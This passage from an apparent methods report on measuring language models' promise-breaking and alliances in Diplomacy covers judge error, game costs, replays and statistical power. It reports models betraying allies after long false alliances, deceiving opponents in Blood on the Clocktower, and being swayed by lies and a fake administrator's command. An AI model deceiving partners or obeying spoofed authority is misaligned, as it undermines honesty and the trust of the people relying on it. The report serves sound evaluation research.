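The first term is the broken promises that the judge catches, and the second is the kept promises that it wrongly counts as broken. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, two models with true rates of 20 and 40 per cent would appear as follows:

| True rate | Broken and caught | Kept but labelled broken | Reported rate |
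|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 0.1 × 80 = 8 | 24% |
| 40% | 0.8 × 40 = 32 | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 38% |

The judge's mistakes shrink the measured gap from 20 points to 14, which is 0.7 of its true size (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The number of games needed to detect a gap is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so the study needs about 1 / 0.7² ≈ 2 times as many games if the scatter of the results stays the same. The increase is smaller when each game contains many promises, because the judge's mistakes then also shrink the real differences between games and so reduce the scatter.

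If the researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can be reversed:

*p* = (reported rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Correcting a reported rate of 24 per cent gives (0.24 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 20 per cent, which is the true rate. The correction removes the bias, but dividing by 0.7 widens the confidence interval.

The situation is worse if the judge makes more mistakes with one model than with another. An equally inaccurate judge makes all the models look more alike, but an unequally inaccurate one can create differences or reverse them. Suppose Model A truly breaks 30 per cent of its promises and Model B breaks 25. A writes short, explicit promises, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 for them. B writes long messages full of conditions and suggestions, and both figures fall to 0.8. The reported rates are:

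A: 0.9 × 30 + 0.05 × 70 = 30.5 per cent

B: 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 75 = 35 per cent

The more reliable model now looks less reliable, and running more games wouldn't correct this. Models differ in ways that could cause this error, such as how much they write, how often they attach conditions, and what kinds of promises they make. GPT-4o might also judge messages from other OpenAI models differently because their style is familiar, though nobody has tested this with promises.

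Researchers therefore have to measure the judge's accuracy separately for each model, by having people label a random sample of that model's promises without knowing which model made them or what the judge decided. To estimate a specificity of about 0.9 to within 5 percentage points, they need about 140 kept promises from each model, and more if many of them come from the same game.

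## What does a game cost, and how can a budget buy more information?

Nearly every remedy described so far, from rotating the seats to checking the judge against people, requires more games or more work on each game. Companies that host language models charge by the token, and charge more for the tokens a model writes (output) than for those it reads (input), so researchers can estimate a game's cost before running it.

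### Counting the tokens

A game with *P* players and *T* turns takes *P* × *T* × *q* requests if each player makes *q* requests per turn. In the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues, seven players play 50 turns. Each player makes five requests per turn, three for rounds of messages, one for a summary and one for the orders. That makes 1,750 requests, or 1,400 without the summaries.

If each request reads 10,000 tokens and writes 2,000, the game uses 17.5 million input tokens and 3.5 million output tokens. OpenAI's product page for its flagship model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. With Astra in every seat, input and output cost $175 each, so the game costs $350, or $50 per seat. Anthropic's rate card lists the same prices for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has limited availability, so a game that mixes the two models also costs about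 $350.

Cheaper models cut the cost substantially. OpenAI charges $4 and $20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, or $20 a seat, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6 Sol, or $10 a seat. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #189*, or about 50 cents a seat. The token counts are the least certain part of these estimates, because a model that reasons at length can write far more than 2,000 tokens per request. If Astra wrote 10,000, the game would cost $1,050.

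Length matters even more if the harness resends everything a player has seen. Suppose the prompt starts with *B* tokens of rules and board, and each turn adds *h* tokens of messages and orders, so that a request on turn *t* reads *B* + *ht* tokens. Over the whole game, the models read

*Pq* × (*BT* + *hT*(*T* + 1)/2) tokens

The last term grows with the square of the number of turns, because on each turn the model rereads the messages from all earlier turns. The table gives the cost with Astra in every seat, first with prompts that stay at 10,000 tokens, then with *B* = 5,000 and *h* = 1,000.

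| Turns | Fixed prompt | Growing prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $175 | $245 |
| 50 | $350 | $709 |
| 100 | $700 | $2,293 |

Going from 50 turns to 100 doubles the first cost and more than triples the second. Astra's input price also doubles once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. At this rate of growth, the prompt would pass that length on turn 268. Games can last longer than that, since the Civilization agent that destroyed Toulouse did so on turn 305.

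Caching reduces the cost of a growing prompt. The host stores the processed beginning of a prompt and charges less when the next request reuses it. Astra's price for cached input is $1 per million tokens instead of $10, and Anthropic charges between a fortieth and a tenth of its normal input price, depending on the model. If nearly all the old text came from the cache, the 50-turn game with a growing prompt would cost about $250 instead of $709. But the host can reuse a stored prompt only up to the first token that has changed, so the harness has to put the permanent text first. The template that Duffy and colleagues print puts the current turn, the player's goals and its labels for other countries before the order history, so the history would miss the cache every time a new turn began.

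Many harnesses shorten the history so that the input doesn't keep growing. In Duffy and colleagues' harness, each model keeps a diary and receives only the current round's messages. In the party-game benchmark described in Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, the models compress the history into a fixed-size memory, partly to imitate players who forget. With either method, the shortened history may leave out a promise.

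### What studies have paid

At 2025 prices, Duffy and colleagues could run a whole game among models with 24 billion parameters for about $1. Their 20-game benchmark cost from $15 for Mistral-Small to $250 for o3, or $0.75 to $12.50 per game. But o3 played only one seat, and Devstral-Small, a cheap model, played the other six. If each small-model seat cost about 11 cents, o3's seat cost nearly $12. A game with o3 in all seven seats would have cost about $83, and 20 such games would have cost roughly $1,660 instead of $250.

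Games also take time. The company Every reported games of up to 36 hours. Researchers can run many games at once, but each step within a game waits for the slowest of the seven models. Slow games also lose some of the benefit of caching, because stored text can expire between turns. Anthropic keeps it for five minutes, or for an hour at a higher price, and a 36-hour game of 80 turns would average 27 minutes per turn.

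These costs influence which models and games researchers test. Liang, in *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, put eleven models into 30 games of battle royale, in which the last player alive wins. The games cost $482, about $16 each. Liang left out frontier models because they would have raised the bill to an estimated $3,000. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* reports that even the simple version of its benchmark, based on the party game Werewolf, uses many tokens, and postpones longer games until Foaster has more credits.

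The most expensive recent study is *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026), published in November. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in the style of Werewolf. A good team plays against an evil team, and only the evil players know who is on which side. Each day all the players vote to execute somebody, and each night the leader of the evil team, the Demon, kills somebody. The good team wins if it executes the Demon in time. Patel ran 386 games, each with copies of one model as the good team and copies of another as the evil team, and spent about $20,000. That is about $52 per game, but it includes the cost of building the harness, so the games themselves cost less.

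Patel ranks GPT-6 Astra first, about 430 Elo points above Claude Opus 4.6, which corresponds to winning about 92 per cent of the games between them. Clocktower Radio, a separate project with the same game, has played 1,560 games among 27 models, an average of about 116 per model, and its 95 per cent margins still range from ±46 to ±130 points. Its ten highest-rated models all lie within 120 points of each other. With a quarter as many games, Patel's margins would be about twice as wide if he tested a similar number of models. A gap of 430 points would still be clear, but the order of models with similar ratings might be unreliable.

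The rules of Clocktower also assign the alliances. In one of Patel's games, an evil player suggested that the Demon accuse it, and when that player was executed, the Demon looked like an honest informer. The coordination was impressive, but the two players were teammates from the start and copies of the same model. The benchmark measures how well a model deceives its opponents and works with its own copies, but not whether it keeps an alliance that it would profit from breaking. For the same $20,000, Patel could have run about 57 games of Diplomacy with Astra in every seat, at $350 per game.

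### Replaying a saved position

Researchers can also spend the budget on replaying single moments instead of whole games. The harness saves the board, diaries, labels and messages, which are all it needs to resume a game from a given point. It then runs the next phase repeatedly from that state, changing one thing between conditions, such as the prompt. Duffy and colleagues, who call this Critical State Analysis, ran 30 to 120 repeats of a phase, using about 1/80 of the tokens that the same number of games to 1930 would have taken. At that rate, 120 repeats use about as many tokens as one and a half games, and Duffy and colleagues put the cost at under $10.

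Replays can also use a discount that live games can't. Anthropic halves its prices for batched requests that don't need an immediate answer. The 120 repeats of a phase don't depend on each other, so they can be batched, but each round of messages in a live game depends on the previous one.

Duffy and colleagues used the method to improve their prompts, with Devstral-Small in every seat. Adding a short list of possible moves, which the prompt already contained in a longer form, raised the share of orders that succeeded. An explanation of support orders with 12 examples also raised it, although it mostly improved ordinary moves and had little effect on support. Early accidents could easily have hidden such differences if the prompts had been compared over whole games.

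Their experiment on persuading copies of Mistral-Small to stop labelling Turkey an enemy also used replays. Every trial started from the same position in spring 1920 and lasted one negotiation phase, with France as the persuader according to the appendix. Each of the six methods got 20 trials. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reason or appeals to empathy and fairness, and the fake administrator's command moved the labels more than twice as far as any other method. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1 were the best persuaders, while GPT-4.1 mini hardly moved the labels except with the fake command.

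The six countries in a trial face the same persuader, so their answers may not be independent. For one persuading model with a success rate of 31 per cent, the standard error would be about 4 percentage points if the 120 answers were independent and about 10 if the six answers in a trial always agreed. All the trials used a single position that the researchers had built. The experiment measured only the labels, so it doesn't show whether Turkey's neighbours would have stopped attacking it.

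### Many repeats or many positions?

Repeating one position more often can't show what a model would do in others. Suppose a researcher wants a model's average promise-breaking rate over all positions of some kind, such as those in which an ally has left a centre undefended. The model's true rate differs between positions, with a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>b</sub>, and repeats of one position differ by chance, with a standard deviation of *σ*<sub>w</sub>. With *S* positions and *r* repeats of each, the variance of the estimated average is

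Var = *σ*<sub>b</sub>²/*S* + *σ*<sub>w</sub>²/(*Sr*)

Take *σ*<sub>b</sub> = 0.2 and *σ*<sub>w</sub> = 0.45, which is near the maximum of 0.5 for an outcome that is either yes or no. There are several ways to spend 120 replays:

| Positions | Repeats of each | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 0.0400 + 0.0017 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.0020 + 0.0017 | 0.06 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.0003 + 0.0017 | 0.045 |

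With one position, nearly all the error comes from the choice of position, and more repeats don't reduce it. The researcher wouldn't notice, because a standard error calculated from the 120 repeats alone would be 0.45 / √120 ≈ 0.04, a fifth of the true figure.

The table suggests using as many positions as possible, but positions aren't free. They should come from different games, because two positions from one game share the same war. If a researcher already has the saved games, one or two replays from each is the best use of the money. If every position requires a new game, and a game costs as much as 80 replays, the cheapest design has about

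*r* = (*σ*<sub>w</sub>/*σ*<sub>b</sub>) × √80 ≈ 20

repeats per position. On a budget of ten games, for example, eight positions with 20 repeats each give a standard error of about 0.08, while four positions with 120 repeats each give about 0.10.

Comparing two models is often easier than measuring one. If both play the same positions, any difficulty that affects them equally cancels out, and *σ*<sub>b</sub> then measures only how much the gap between them varies across positions. Results from a single position can still mislead, because Model A may be more loyal than Model B when it is winning and less loyal when it is in danger.

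Replays also start too late to show how a model gets into a position. A cautious model might never give an ally a tempting chance to betray it, or might never form the alliance at all. A whole game would show this, but in a replay every model inherits the same alliance, along with a diary that another model may have written. Some models may follow the plans in that diary more faithfully than others. Researchers who pick dramatic moments to replay bring back the problem of selected episodes, so they should fix a rule for choosing positions beforehand, such as taking the first turn of each game on which the focal model could capture an ally's centre.

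### Subtracting luck

Another way to get more information from each game is to estimate how lucky a player was and subtract that from its result. DORA, the Diplomacy program from 2021, often chose its orders at random from several good options, since a predictable player is easy to beat. Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small guessing game. A player chooses its first option 60 per cent of the time and its second 40 per cent of the time. Against the opponent's choice, the first option turns out to be worth 2 points and the second −3, so the player's average score would be 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 points. If the player drew the first option, it was lucky by 2 points, and the researchers can subtract them.

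They did the same on every turn of DORA's games:

adjusted result = result − sum over turns of (value of the orders it played − average value of the orders it might have played)

The luck in a program's random choice of orders is the estimated value of the orders it drew minus the average value of all the options it considered, weighted by their probabilities. Both values take the opponent's actual orders as given and come from a neural network that estimates how likely a player is to win from a position. Luck averages to zero over the program's random draws, so subtracting it doesn't favour either side, even if the network's estimates are poor, though poor estimates make the method less useful. The method requires the probability of every option the program considered and an estimate of each option's value.

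DORA played 13 games as France against strong human players in the two-player version of Diplomacy, without messages. Its raw average score was 73 per cent, with a standard error of 12 points. After the adjustment, the score was 66 per cent, with a standard error of 7 points. Getting the same reduction in error by playing more games would have taken (12/7)² ≈ 3 times as many. That estimate is rough, because the figures are rounded and come from only 13 games. In informal tests, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the variance fell by a factor of about two. DORA won all 13 games as Austria, so its raw scores on that side didn't vary. The adjusted average over both sides was 78 per cent, which implies about 90 per cent as Austria. The researchers had committed to the adjustment before they compiled the final results, so they couldn't choose whichever figure looked better.

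Poker researchers have a more general version, called AIVAT. It also subtracts the luck of the cards, and it can use the strategy of any player whose action probabilities the researchers know. In Diplomacy, the only luck to subtract comes from the players' own choices.

The method is harder to apply to language models, because a model produces text instead of a list of moves with probabilities. A researcher can estimate the probabilities by asking the model for its orders 20 times each turn and using only one of the answers. With cached input, doing this for Astra in one seat would add about $105 to the $350 game, and doing it in all seven seats would roughly triple the cost. Sampling one seat removes the luck of only one player in seven, and Bakhtin and colleagues expected the method to work particularly well with two players. Sampling all seven would be worthwhile only if it made each game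 as informative as about three ordinary games. In both cases, the researcher also needs an estimate of a position's value, perhaps from the results of earlier games with the same models.

Promise-breaking rates benefit less. A researcher could replace each kept or broken promise with the model's probability of breaking it, estimated by sampling the same orders repeatedly. This removes the randomness in individual draws, but not the differences between games. For the invented model that made 100 promises in each game, with an intraclass correlation of 0.13, individual draws account for only about 6 per cent of the variance in a game's rate. To remove more, the researcher would need to predict how each turn's orders change the number of promises the model will break later, which is harder than estimating who is winning.

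### Cheaper games

Stopping a game early saves money but removes the late turns, when alliances are under the most strain. According to Every, o3 maintained false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners, so some of these alliances would have looked loyal in a game that ended after 20 turns. Duffy and colleagues' harness also gives each model the year in which the game ends. On the last turns, players have no reason to fear revenge, and these turns make up a larger share of a short game.

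Cutting the three rounds of negotiation to one would reduce the requests per turn from five to three and the cost of the Astra game from $350 to $210. But because all the players write at the same time, nobody could answer an offer before the orders were due. An answer requires a second round, and a counter-offer requires a third. More proposals would go unanswered, so a judge that counts "Let's attack Germany" as a promise would record more false betrayals.

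Recording finer outcomes than wins and losses uses no extra tokens and gives more information about how close each game was. Suppose a model's final number of centres follows a bell curve and only the top seventh of results count as wins. Comparing two models by wins would then take about 2.4 times as many games as comparing them by centres. In Liang's battle royale, three of the eleven models never won. A model with an average chance of winning would also win none of its 30 games about 6 per cent of the time, so these zeros are weak evidence that the three models are worse than average. Liang also awarded points for finishing position, which use information from every game. For alliances, the turn on which a model first breaks a promise is more informative than whether it ever does, but measuring it relies more heavily on the judge.

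Using cheaper models as opponents saves the most money. A game with Astra in one seat and Claude Haiku 5.5 in the other six costs about $53 instead of $350, but it shows only how Astra treats much weaker players.

Pairing can reduce the number of games needed. Two models play the same seat against the same opponents in separate games, and the researcher analyses the difference within each pair. If the correlation between the two results is *c*, the study needs (1 − *c*) times as many games as it would without pairing. In Clocktower Radio, each match consists of two games with the same roles and the teams swapped, so neither model benefits from the good team's advantage (it won 60 per cent of the 1,560 games). Pairing corrects that bias even if *c* is zero, but it reduces noise only if *c* is positive. Two games of Diplomacy that start from the same opening soon diverge, so *c* is probably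 close to zero.

Researchers can raise *c*, the correlation between the results of paired games, by starting both games from the same saved position in the middle of a war, with a different model taking over the seat in each. If *c* were 0.5, detecting a 2-point difference in the benchmark of Duffy and colleagues would take 110 games per model instead of 220, and each game would skip the turns before the saved position. Each pair should start from a position in a different game, because results from a hundred pairs that share one position would apply only to that position.

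## What design, and how many games, would support a claim about alliances?

The number of games a study needs depends on what its researchers want to claim. One well-recorded game can show that a model is capable of betraying an ally. Showing that one model is generally more treacherous than another may take hundreds of games against many opponents.

### Five kinds of claim

| Claim | Example | What it needs |
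|---|---|---|
| A behaviour can occur | Model A can betray an ally | One game with complete records, including a plan written before the orders |
| A rate in one set-up | As France, against six copies of one model, A betrays an ally in 30 per cent of games | Many games of exactly that set-up |
| A difference between two models | In that set-up, A breaks more promises than B | The same seat, opponents and prompts for both models |
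| A trait | A breaks more promises than B in general | All seven seats and many different sets of opponents |
| The effect of a rule | A betrays less often when the rules allow shared draws | Games, or replays of a saved position, that differ only in that rule |

A researcher looking for a rare behaviour has to run enough games for it to appear. If a model betrays an ally in one game out of ten, 22 games give a 90 per cent chance of seeing at least one betrayal.

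After *n* games without a betrayal, the highest rate that remains plausible is

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

If a model has no recorded betrayals in 20 games, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of games in which it betrays an ally is about 14 per cent, because a model that betrays in 14 per cent of its games would get through 20 without a betrayal about one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the number of games gives nearly the same limit. Claiming a rate below 5 per cent takes 59 games without a betrayal, and claiming one below 1 per cent takes 299. If the judge catches only 80 per cent of betrayals, the limit after 20 games rises to about 17 per cent.

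Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) publish limits of this kind in *GVGAI-LLM*, a test built on simple single-player arcade games. Each of their nine models played Boulder Dash 25 times without winning, and their slightly different formula gives each model's win rate an upper limit of 13 per cent.

When a behaviour is fairly common, the researcher needs a narrow interval around its rate. *RuleSmith* notes that 100 games give an interval of about 10 percentage points either side of a rate near 50 per cent. Narrowing this to 5 points either side takes nearly 400 games.

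Testing whether a rule affects two models differently, for example whether allowing draws makes A more loyal but not B, takes four times as many games as testing for an effect of the same size on one model. The researcher needs four groups of games instead of two, and each group must be twice as large.

### How many games a comparison needs

For a comparison of two rates, such as win rates of *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, each model needs about

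*n* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

games. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The first number sets the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent, and the second sets the statistical power at 80 per cent. With win rates of 20 and 40 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.04 ≈ 79 games.

A promise-breaking rate is different, because each game produces a percentage instead of a win or a loss. The formula for comparing two averages uses the standard deviations between games, *σ*<sub>A</sub> and *σ*<sub>B</sub>, and the difference *d* that the researcher wants to detect:

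*n* = 7.85 × (*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²) / *d*²

If both standard deviations are 0.2 (20 percentage points) and the difference is 0.1, this gives 7.85 × 0.08 / 0.01 ≈ 63 games for each model.

| What the study compares | Standard deviation between games | Games per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Win rates of 10% and 50% | set by the rates | 17 |
| Win rates of 20% and 40% | set by the rates | 79 |
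| Win rates of 1 in 7 and 1 in 4 | set by the rates | 212 |
| Win rates of 40% and 50% | set by the rates | 385 |
| Promise-breaking rates 20 points apart | 20 points | 16 |
| Promise-breaking rates 10 points apart | 20 points | 63 |
| Promise-breaking rates 10 points apart | 30 points | 142 |
| Promise-breaking rates 5 points apart | 20 points | 252 |

The formulas slightly underestimate the number of games needed when they give fewer than about 20. The standard deviation of 20 points is an assumption, close to the 19 points of the invented model in the first section, and the true figure may vary by model. If it is 30 points, 63 games per model is less than half the number needed.

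The number of games needed depends just as much on the size of the difference that researchers assume. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), which compares models with people in a two-player game, calculates that it needs about 36 agents per group to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, a large effect. For 0.5 standard deviations, the same calculation would give about 90 agents per group, more than the 49 that the study guarantees. A promise-breaking gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of 20 is also an effect of 0.5. Researchers should therefore calculate the number of games from the smallest difference that would matter to them.

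### When more runs stop helping

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, published in October 2026, includes a power analysis showing that even very short games can need many runs. Ten models played each other in five single-round, two-player games, with 300 runs of each match-up. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the smallest score gap that a given number of runs could detect and checked whether the actual gap was larger. The share of detectable gaps stopped rising at about 150 runs per match-up, but in some games the gaps were too small to detect even with 300.

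Ranking models can take many games, partly because models sometimes play almost identically. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides a budget among several battlefields, and nearly all the models divided it evenly. It took 200 runs for the order of two models to match the final order 95 per cent of the time. In Cournot Duopoly, a game about how much two competing firms produce, 20 runs were enough.

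The formula in the analysis also explains why extra runs stop helping. If two models each play *K* runs against each of *M* opponents, the smallest detectable gap is

2.8 × √[(*ω*² + (*σ*<sub>A</sub>² + *σ*<sub>B</sub>²) / *K*) / *M*]

Here *σ*<sub>A</sub> and *σ*<sub>B</sub> measure how much each model's score varies between runs against the same opponent, and *ω* measures how much the gap between the two models changes from one opponent to the next. More runs shrink the *σ* term in the formula but not the *ω* term. The study had eight opponents for each pair, and 2.8 / √8 ≈ 1, so reliably detecting a gap smaller than *ω* would have required more opponents, however many runs it used.

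The 150-run figure comes from single rounds between two players who can't talk, so it isn't a recommendation for Diplomacy. The formula still applies, because a model's conduct in long games also depends on its opponents, probably more than it does in single rounds.

### A full study of two models

Suppose researchers want to find out whether model A breaks more promises than model B in Diplomacy. They want the answer to hold for all seven seats and for a varied group of opponents, and they want to detect a difference of 10 points. The table above gives 63 games per model, which they can arrange as nine sets of opponents times seven seats:

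1. List a pool of 18 opponent models that includes neither A nor B. Shuffle the list and deal it into three sets of six. Do this three times to get nine sets, with every model in three of them.
2. Have A join each set of opponents for seven games, once in each seat, using a seating plan that also changes its neighbours.
3. Have B play the same 63 games, in the same seats and against the same opponents.
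4. Alternate A's games with B's, in case a company changes a model during the study.

This makes 126 games, played at nine tables, each with six fixed opponents and either A or B. The researchers can also write nine versions of the prompt and use a different one at each table, which keeps the result from depending on a single wording without adding games.

The primary outcome, the one measurement that decides the question, is the share of its promises that the focal model broke in each game, with every game counted equally. A promise counts as broken only if none of the model's attempted orders would have kept it, so that rejected orders don't look like betrayals. A language model judges the promises, and people check a sample of its decisions for A and for B. Games in which the focal model made no promises have no rate, so the researchers leave them out and report how many there were for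 each model.

The simplest analysis starts by averaging A's seven rates at each table and subtracting B's average, which gives nine differences. If A and B were equally reliable, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The researchers can therefore flip the signs of the nine differences in all 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 possible ways and average them each time. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average.

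A mixed model uses the individual games instead. It is a regression that treats some of its terms as random draws from a larger population:

rate = *μ* + seat + *u* + (*β* + *v*) × *A* + noise

*A* is 1 in model A's games and 0 in model B's, so *β* is the average difference between the models, which the study tries to estimate. The term *u* allows the overall level of promise-breaking to vary from table to table, and *v* allows the difference between A and B to vary too. Researchers often include *u* but leave out *v*, which assumes that A and B differ by the same amount whoever their opponents are. If they don't, the interval for *β* comes out too narrow.

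### Nine tables may be too few

The formula that gave 63 games treats every game as independent evidence. But the support for a claim about opponents in general depends on how many different sets of opponents the models played, and this study has nine. The next table shows the study's power to detect a true difference of 10 points. The calculation uses the nine differences between A and B, one for each set of opponents. It assumes a standard deviation of 20 points between games against the same set, and tries several values for how much the difference between A and B varies from set to set. The last column shows the power if the same 126 games covered 63 different sets of opponents, with A and B each playing one game against each set.

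| Variation in the A–B difference between tables (standard deviation) | 9 tables, 7 seats each | 63 tables, 1 seat each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 69% | 79% |
| 5 points | 61% | 78% |
| 10 points | 44% | 74% |
| 15 points | 30% | 68% |

Even if the difference were the same at every table, the study would have less than 80 per cent power, because nine numbers allow only a rough estimate of how much they vary. If the difference varies by 10 points between tables, the study would detect it less than half the time. Reaching 80 per cent power with seven games per model at each table would then take 19 tables and 266 games.

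Using a new set of opponents for every pair of games takes no extra computation, since each game needs six opponents anyway. Each model would still play every seat nine times. The estimates in the last column are somewhat optimistic because 63 sets drawn from 18 models overlap heavily, and the number of distinct models in the pool then becomes the limiting factor. The nine fixed tables still have one advantage, which is that each model plays all seven seats against the same opponents, so the researchers can see whether A is unusually treacherous toward a particular group.

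The cost of 126 games depends mainly on the opponents. The 2025 games run by Duffy and colleagues, with cheap opponents, cost $0.75 to $12.50 each, so 126 games at those rates would cost about $95 to $1,575. At $52 a game, the average in Patel's Blood on the Clocktower benchmark, they would cost about $6,550. With GPT-6 Astra in every seat, at $350 a game, they would cost $44,100. A pool of 18 models would mix cheap and expensive ones, so its cost would fall between these totals.

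### Estimating power by simulation

The formulas assume simple data, and long games rarely provide it. A model may keep nearly all its promises in most games and break nearly all of them in a few, or it may make 200 promises in one game and ten in another. Researchers can handle such cases by simulating the whole study on a computer:

1. Play some pilot games and measure how much the results vary between games, seats and sets of opponents.
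2. Write a program that generates made-up results with the same variation and a chosen difference between the models, such as 10 points.
3. Generate a complete study, analyse it exactly as the real one will be analysed, and note whether the difference is statistically significant.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
5. Set the difference to zero and run the program again. About 5 per cent of the studies should now be significant, and a much higher share means that the analysis is faulty.

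*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of persuasion, deception and coercion between agents, planned its sample this way, using variances from a pilot run. It calculated the smallest detectable effect at three levels of detail: three averages by type of influence, 12 averages by type and environment, and 216 results for single pairs of models. At the finest level, a result needs a p-value below 0.05 / 216 ≈ 0.0002. The study also marks the estimates that would need an effect of at least 40 percentage points to reach 80 per cent power, so readers can see in advance which of its claims could be reliable.

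Twenty pilot games give only a rough estimate of the variation, so the number of games needed for a 10-point difference, estimated at 63, could be anywhere from 36 to 134. The pilot also has to include several sets of opponents, because researchers can't estimate from one set how much the difference between A and B changes with the opponents. They shouldn't plan the main study around the difference seen in the pilot, since a pilot that looks promising has usually overestimated that difference by chance.

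### Many comparisons

A contest among 18 models allows 153 pairwise comparisons. If all the models were equally loyal, about eight of those comparisons would still be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here, it raises the number of games needed per model from 63 to about 158.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni's correction. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results reported as significant, rather than the chance of getting any. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with 0.05 × rank / number of tests. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results pass. Bonferroni's correction uses a threshold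 of 0.01 for all five, so only the first passes.

With too few runs per model, even a large difference can fail to reach significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Li and colleagues ran each model five times on each level of six arcade games and made 697 comparisons between models. None was significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Even if one model won all five runs and the other lost all five, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.008, and at least 111 of the 697 comparisons would have to split this completely for any of them to pass. With nine runs per model on each level, a complete split would have passed even Bonferroni's correction.

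Li and colleagues acknowledge that five runs per level give little power and point out that many of the gaps are very large. They are less careful about their 55 comparisons between prompts with and without the recent history of the game. None of these was significant either, and they therefore suggest that the models' main difficulty is spatial reasoning, not memory. But combining the five levels of the game Aliens reveals a clear effect for Llama 3.2 90B. It won none of its 25 runs without the history and 13 of 25 with it, a gap that would arise by chance about three times in 100,000. The researchers missed this effect because they tested each level separately.

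A study of alliances should choose one main comparison that is as broad as its claim. If the claim is that A breaks more promises than B, the study needs one test of the average difference, and it can report results for each of the seven seats and four types of promise as extra detail.

### Stopping early

Games of Diplomacy are expensive, so researchers naturally check the results as they come in and stop once the difference is significant. This produces more false findings, because each check is another opportunity for a chance difference to reach significance. With three equally spaced checks at the 5 per cent level, two equally good models would appear to differ in about 11 per cent of studies, and with five checks, in about 14 per cent.

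Researchers can check the results before all the games are played if they fix the number of checks beforehand and use stricter thresholds. For three equally spaced checks, the common O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a p-value below 0.0005 at the first, 0.014 at the second and 0.045 at the last. This keeps the total chance of a false positive at 5 per cent and lets researchers stop after a third or two-thirds of the games if the difference is very large.

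The study with nine tables can't use this rule with a sign-flip test. After six tables, there are only 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 / 64 ≈ 0.03, above the threshold of 0.014. With 63 different sets of opponents, the researchers could check after 21 and 42 sets without this problem.

Researchers can also stop running games early for reasons unrelated to the results, such as running out of money or a company withdrawing a model. They should then report the reason, and give the result with the wider interval that fewer games produce.

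### Showing that two models don't differ

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that two models behave alike, because the study may have been too small to find a difference. In *RuleSmith*, the Empire won 47.6 per cent of 500 games after the program had adjusted the rules. That rate didn't differ significantly from 50 per cent (p = 0.30), but the researchers caution that this doesn't establish that the true rate lies between 45 and 55 per cent.

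An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter. The researcher chooses the range of differences that would be unimportant, then checks that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies within it. (The interval is 90 per cent because the method tests each end of the range at the 5 per cent level.) For the 500 games in *RuleSmith*, the interval for the win rate runs from about 44 to 51 per cent. This extends below the range of 45 to 55, so the data don't show that the game is balanced to within 5 points. If the true rate were exactly 50 per cent, the researcher would need about 860 games for an 80 per cent chance of showing that balance.

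A claim such as "the new model is as loyal as the old one" needs at least as much evidence as a claim that they differ. If promise-breaking rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 69 games per model to show that two equally reliable models are within 10 points of each other, and about 275 to show that they are within 5. These numbers assume that the difference between the models doesn't change with the opponents.

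### Registering the plan

Once the games are finished, a researcher can analyse them in many reasonable ways. For example, the researcher can weight every promise equally or every game equally when calculating the promise-breaking rate, and can include or exclude broken offers of joint attack. If a researcher tries five unrelated measures and reports whichever is significant, the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 per cent. The researcher may do this honestly, trying a second measure because the first seemed flawed.

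Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing their outcome or analysis after seeing the results. Before playing the games, they publish a dated plan that names the primary outcome, the seats, the opponent pool, the number of games, the stopping rule and the analysis. They can still explore the data further, as long as they label those results as exploratory. The text of the judge's prompt belongs in the plan, because changing which messages count as promises can change the ranking of the models.

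Labeling analyses as main or exploratory is a weaker safeguard when the labels are added after the data have been collected. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a study of 3,615 recorded games simulating a dispute over Greenland, separates its main analysis, which covers only games in English, from exploratory comparisons between languages. Readers can therefore see which results to trust more. But the researchers introduced the separation in a revision, after finding problems with the data in the other languages, so readers can't rule out that the results influenced the choice.

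The researchers should also state in the plan which games they will exclude. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* has a strict check that drops every game in which a default answer replaced a model's own even once. This is reasonable for short games. But a game of Diplomacy has 1,750 requests, so if one request in 1,000 failed, the check would drop about 83 per cent of games, and the remaining games would mostly be ones that ended early. Lorè and colleagues have a better approach when failures are few. They excluded 39 of their 19,200 pairs because of errors, then repeated the analysis with the usable parts of those games included. None of the 96 comparisons gained or lost significance.

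### When a small study is enough

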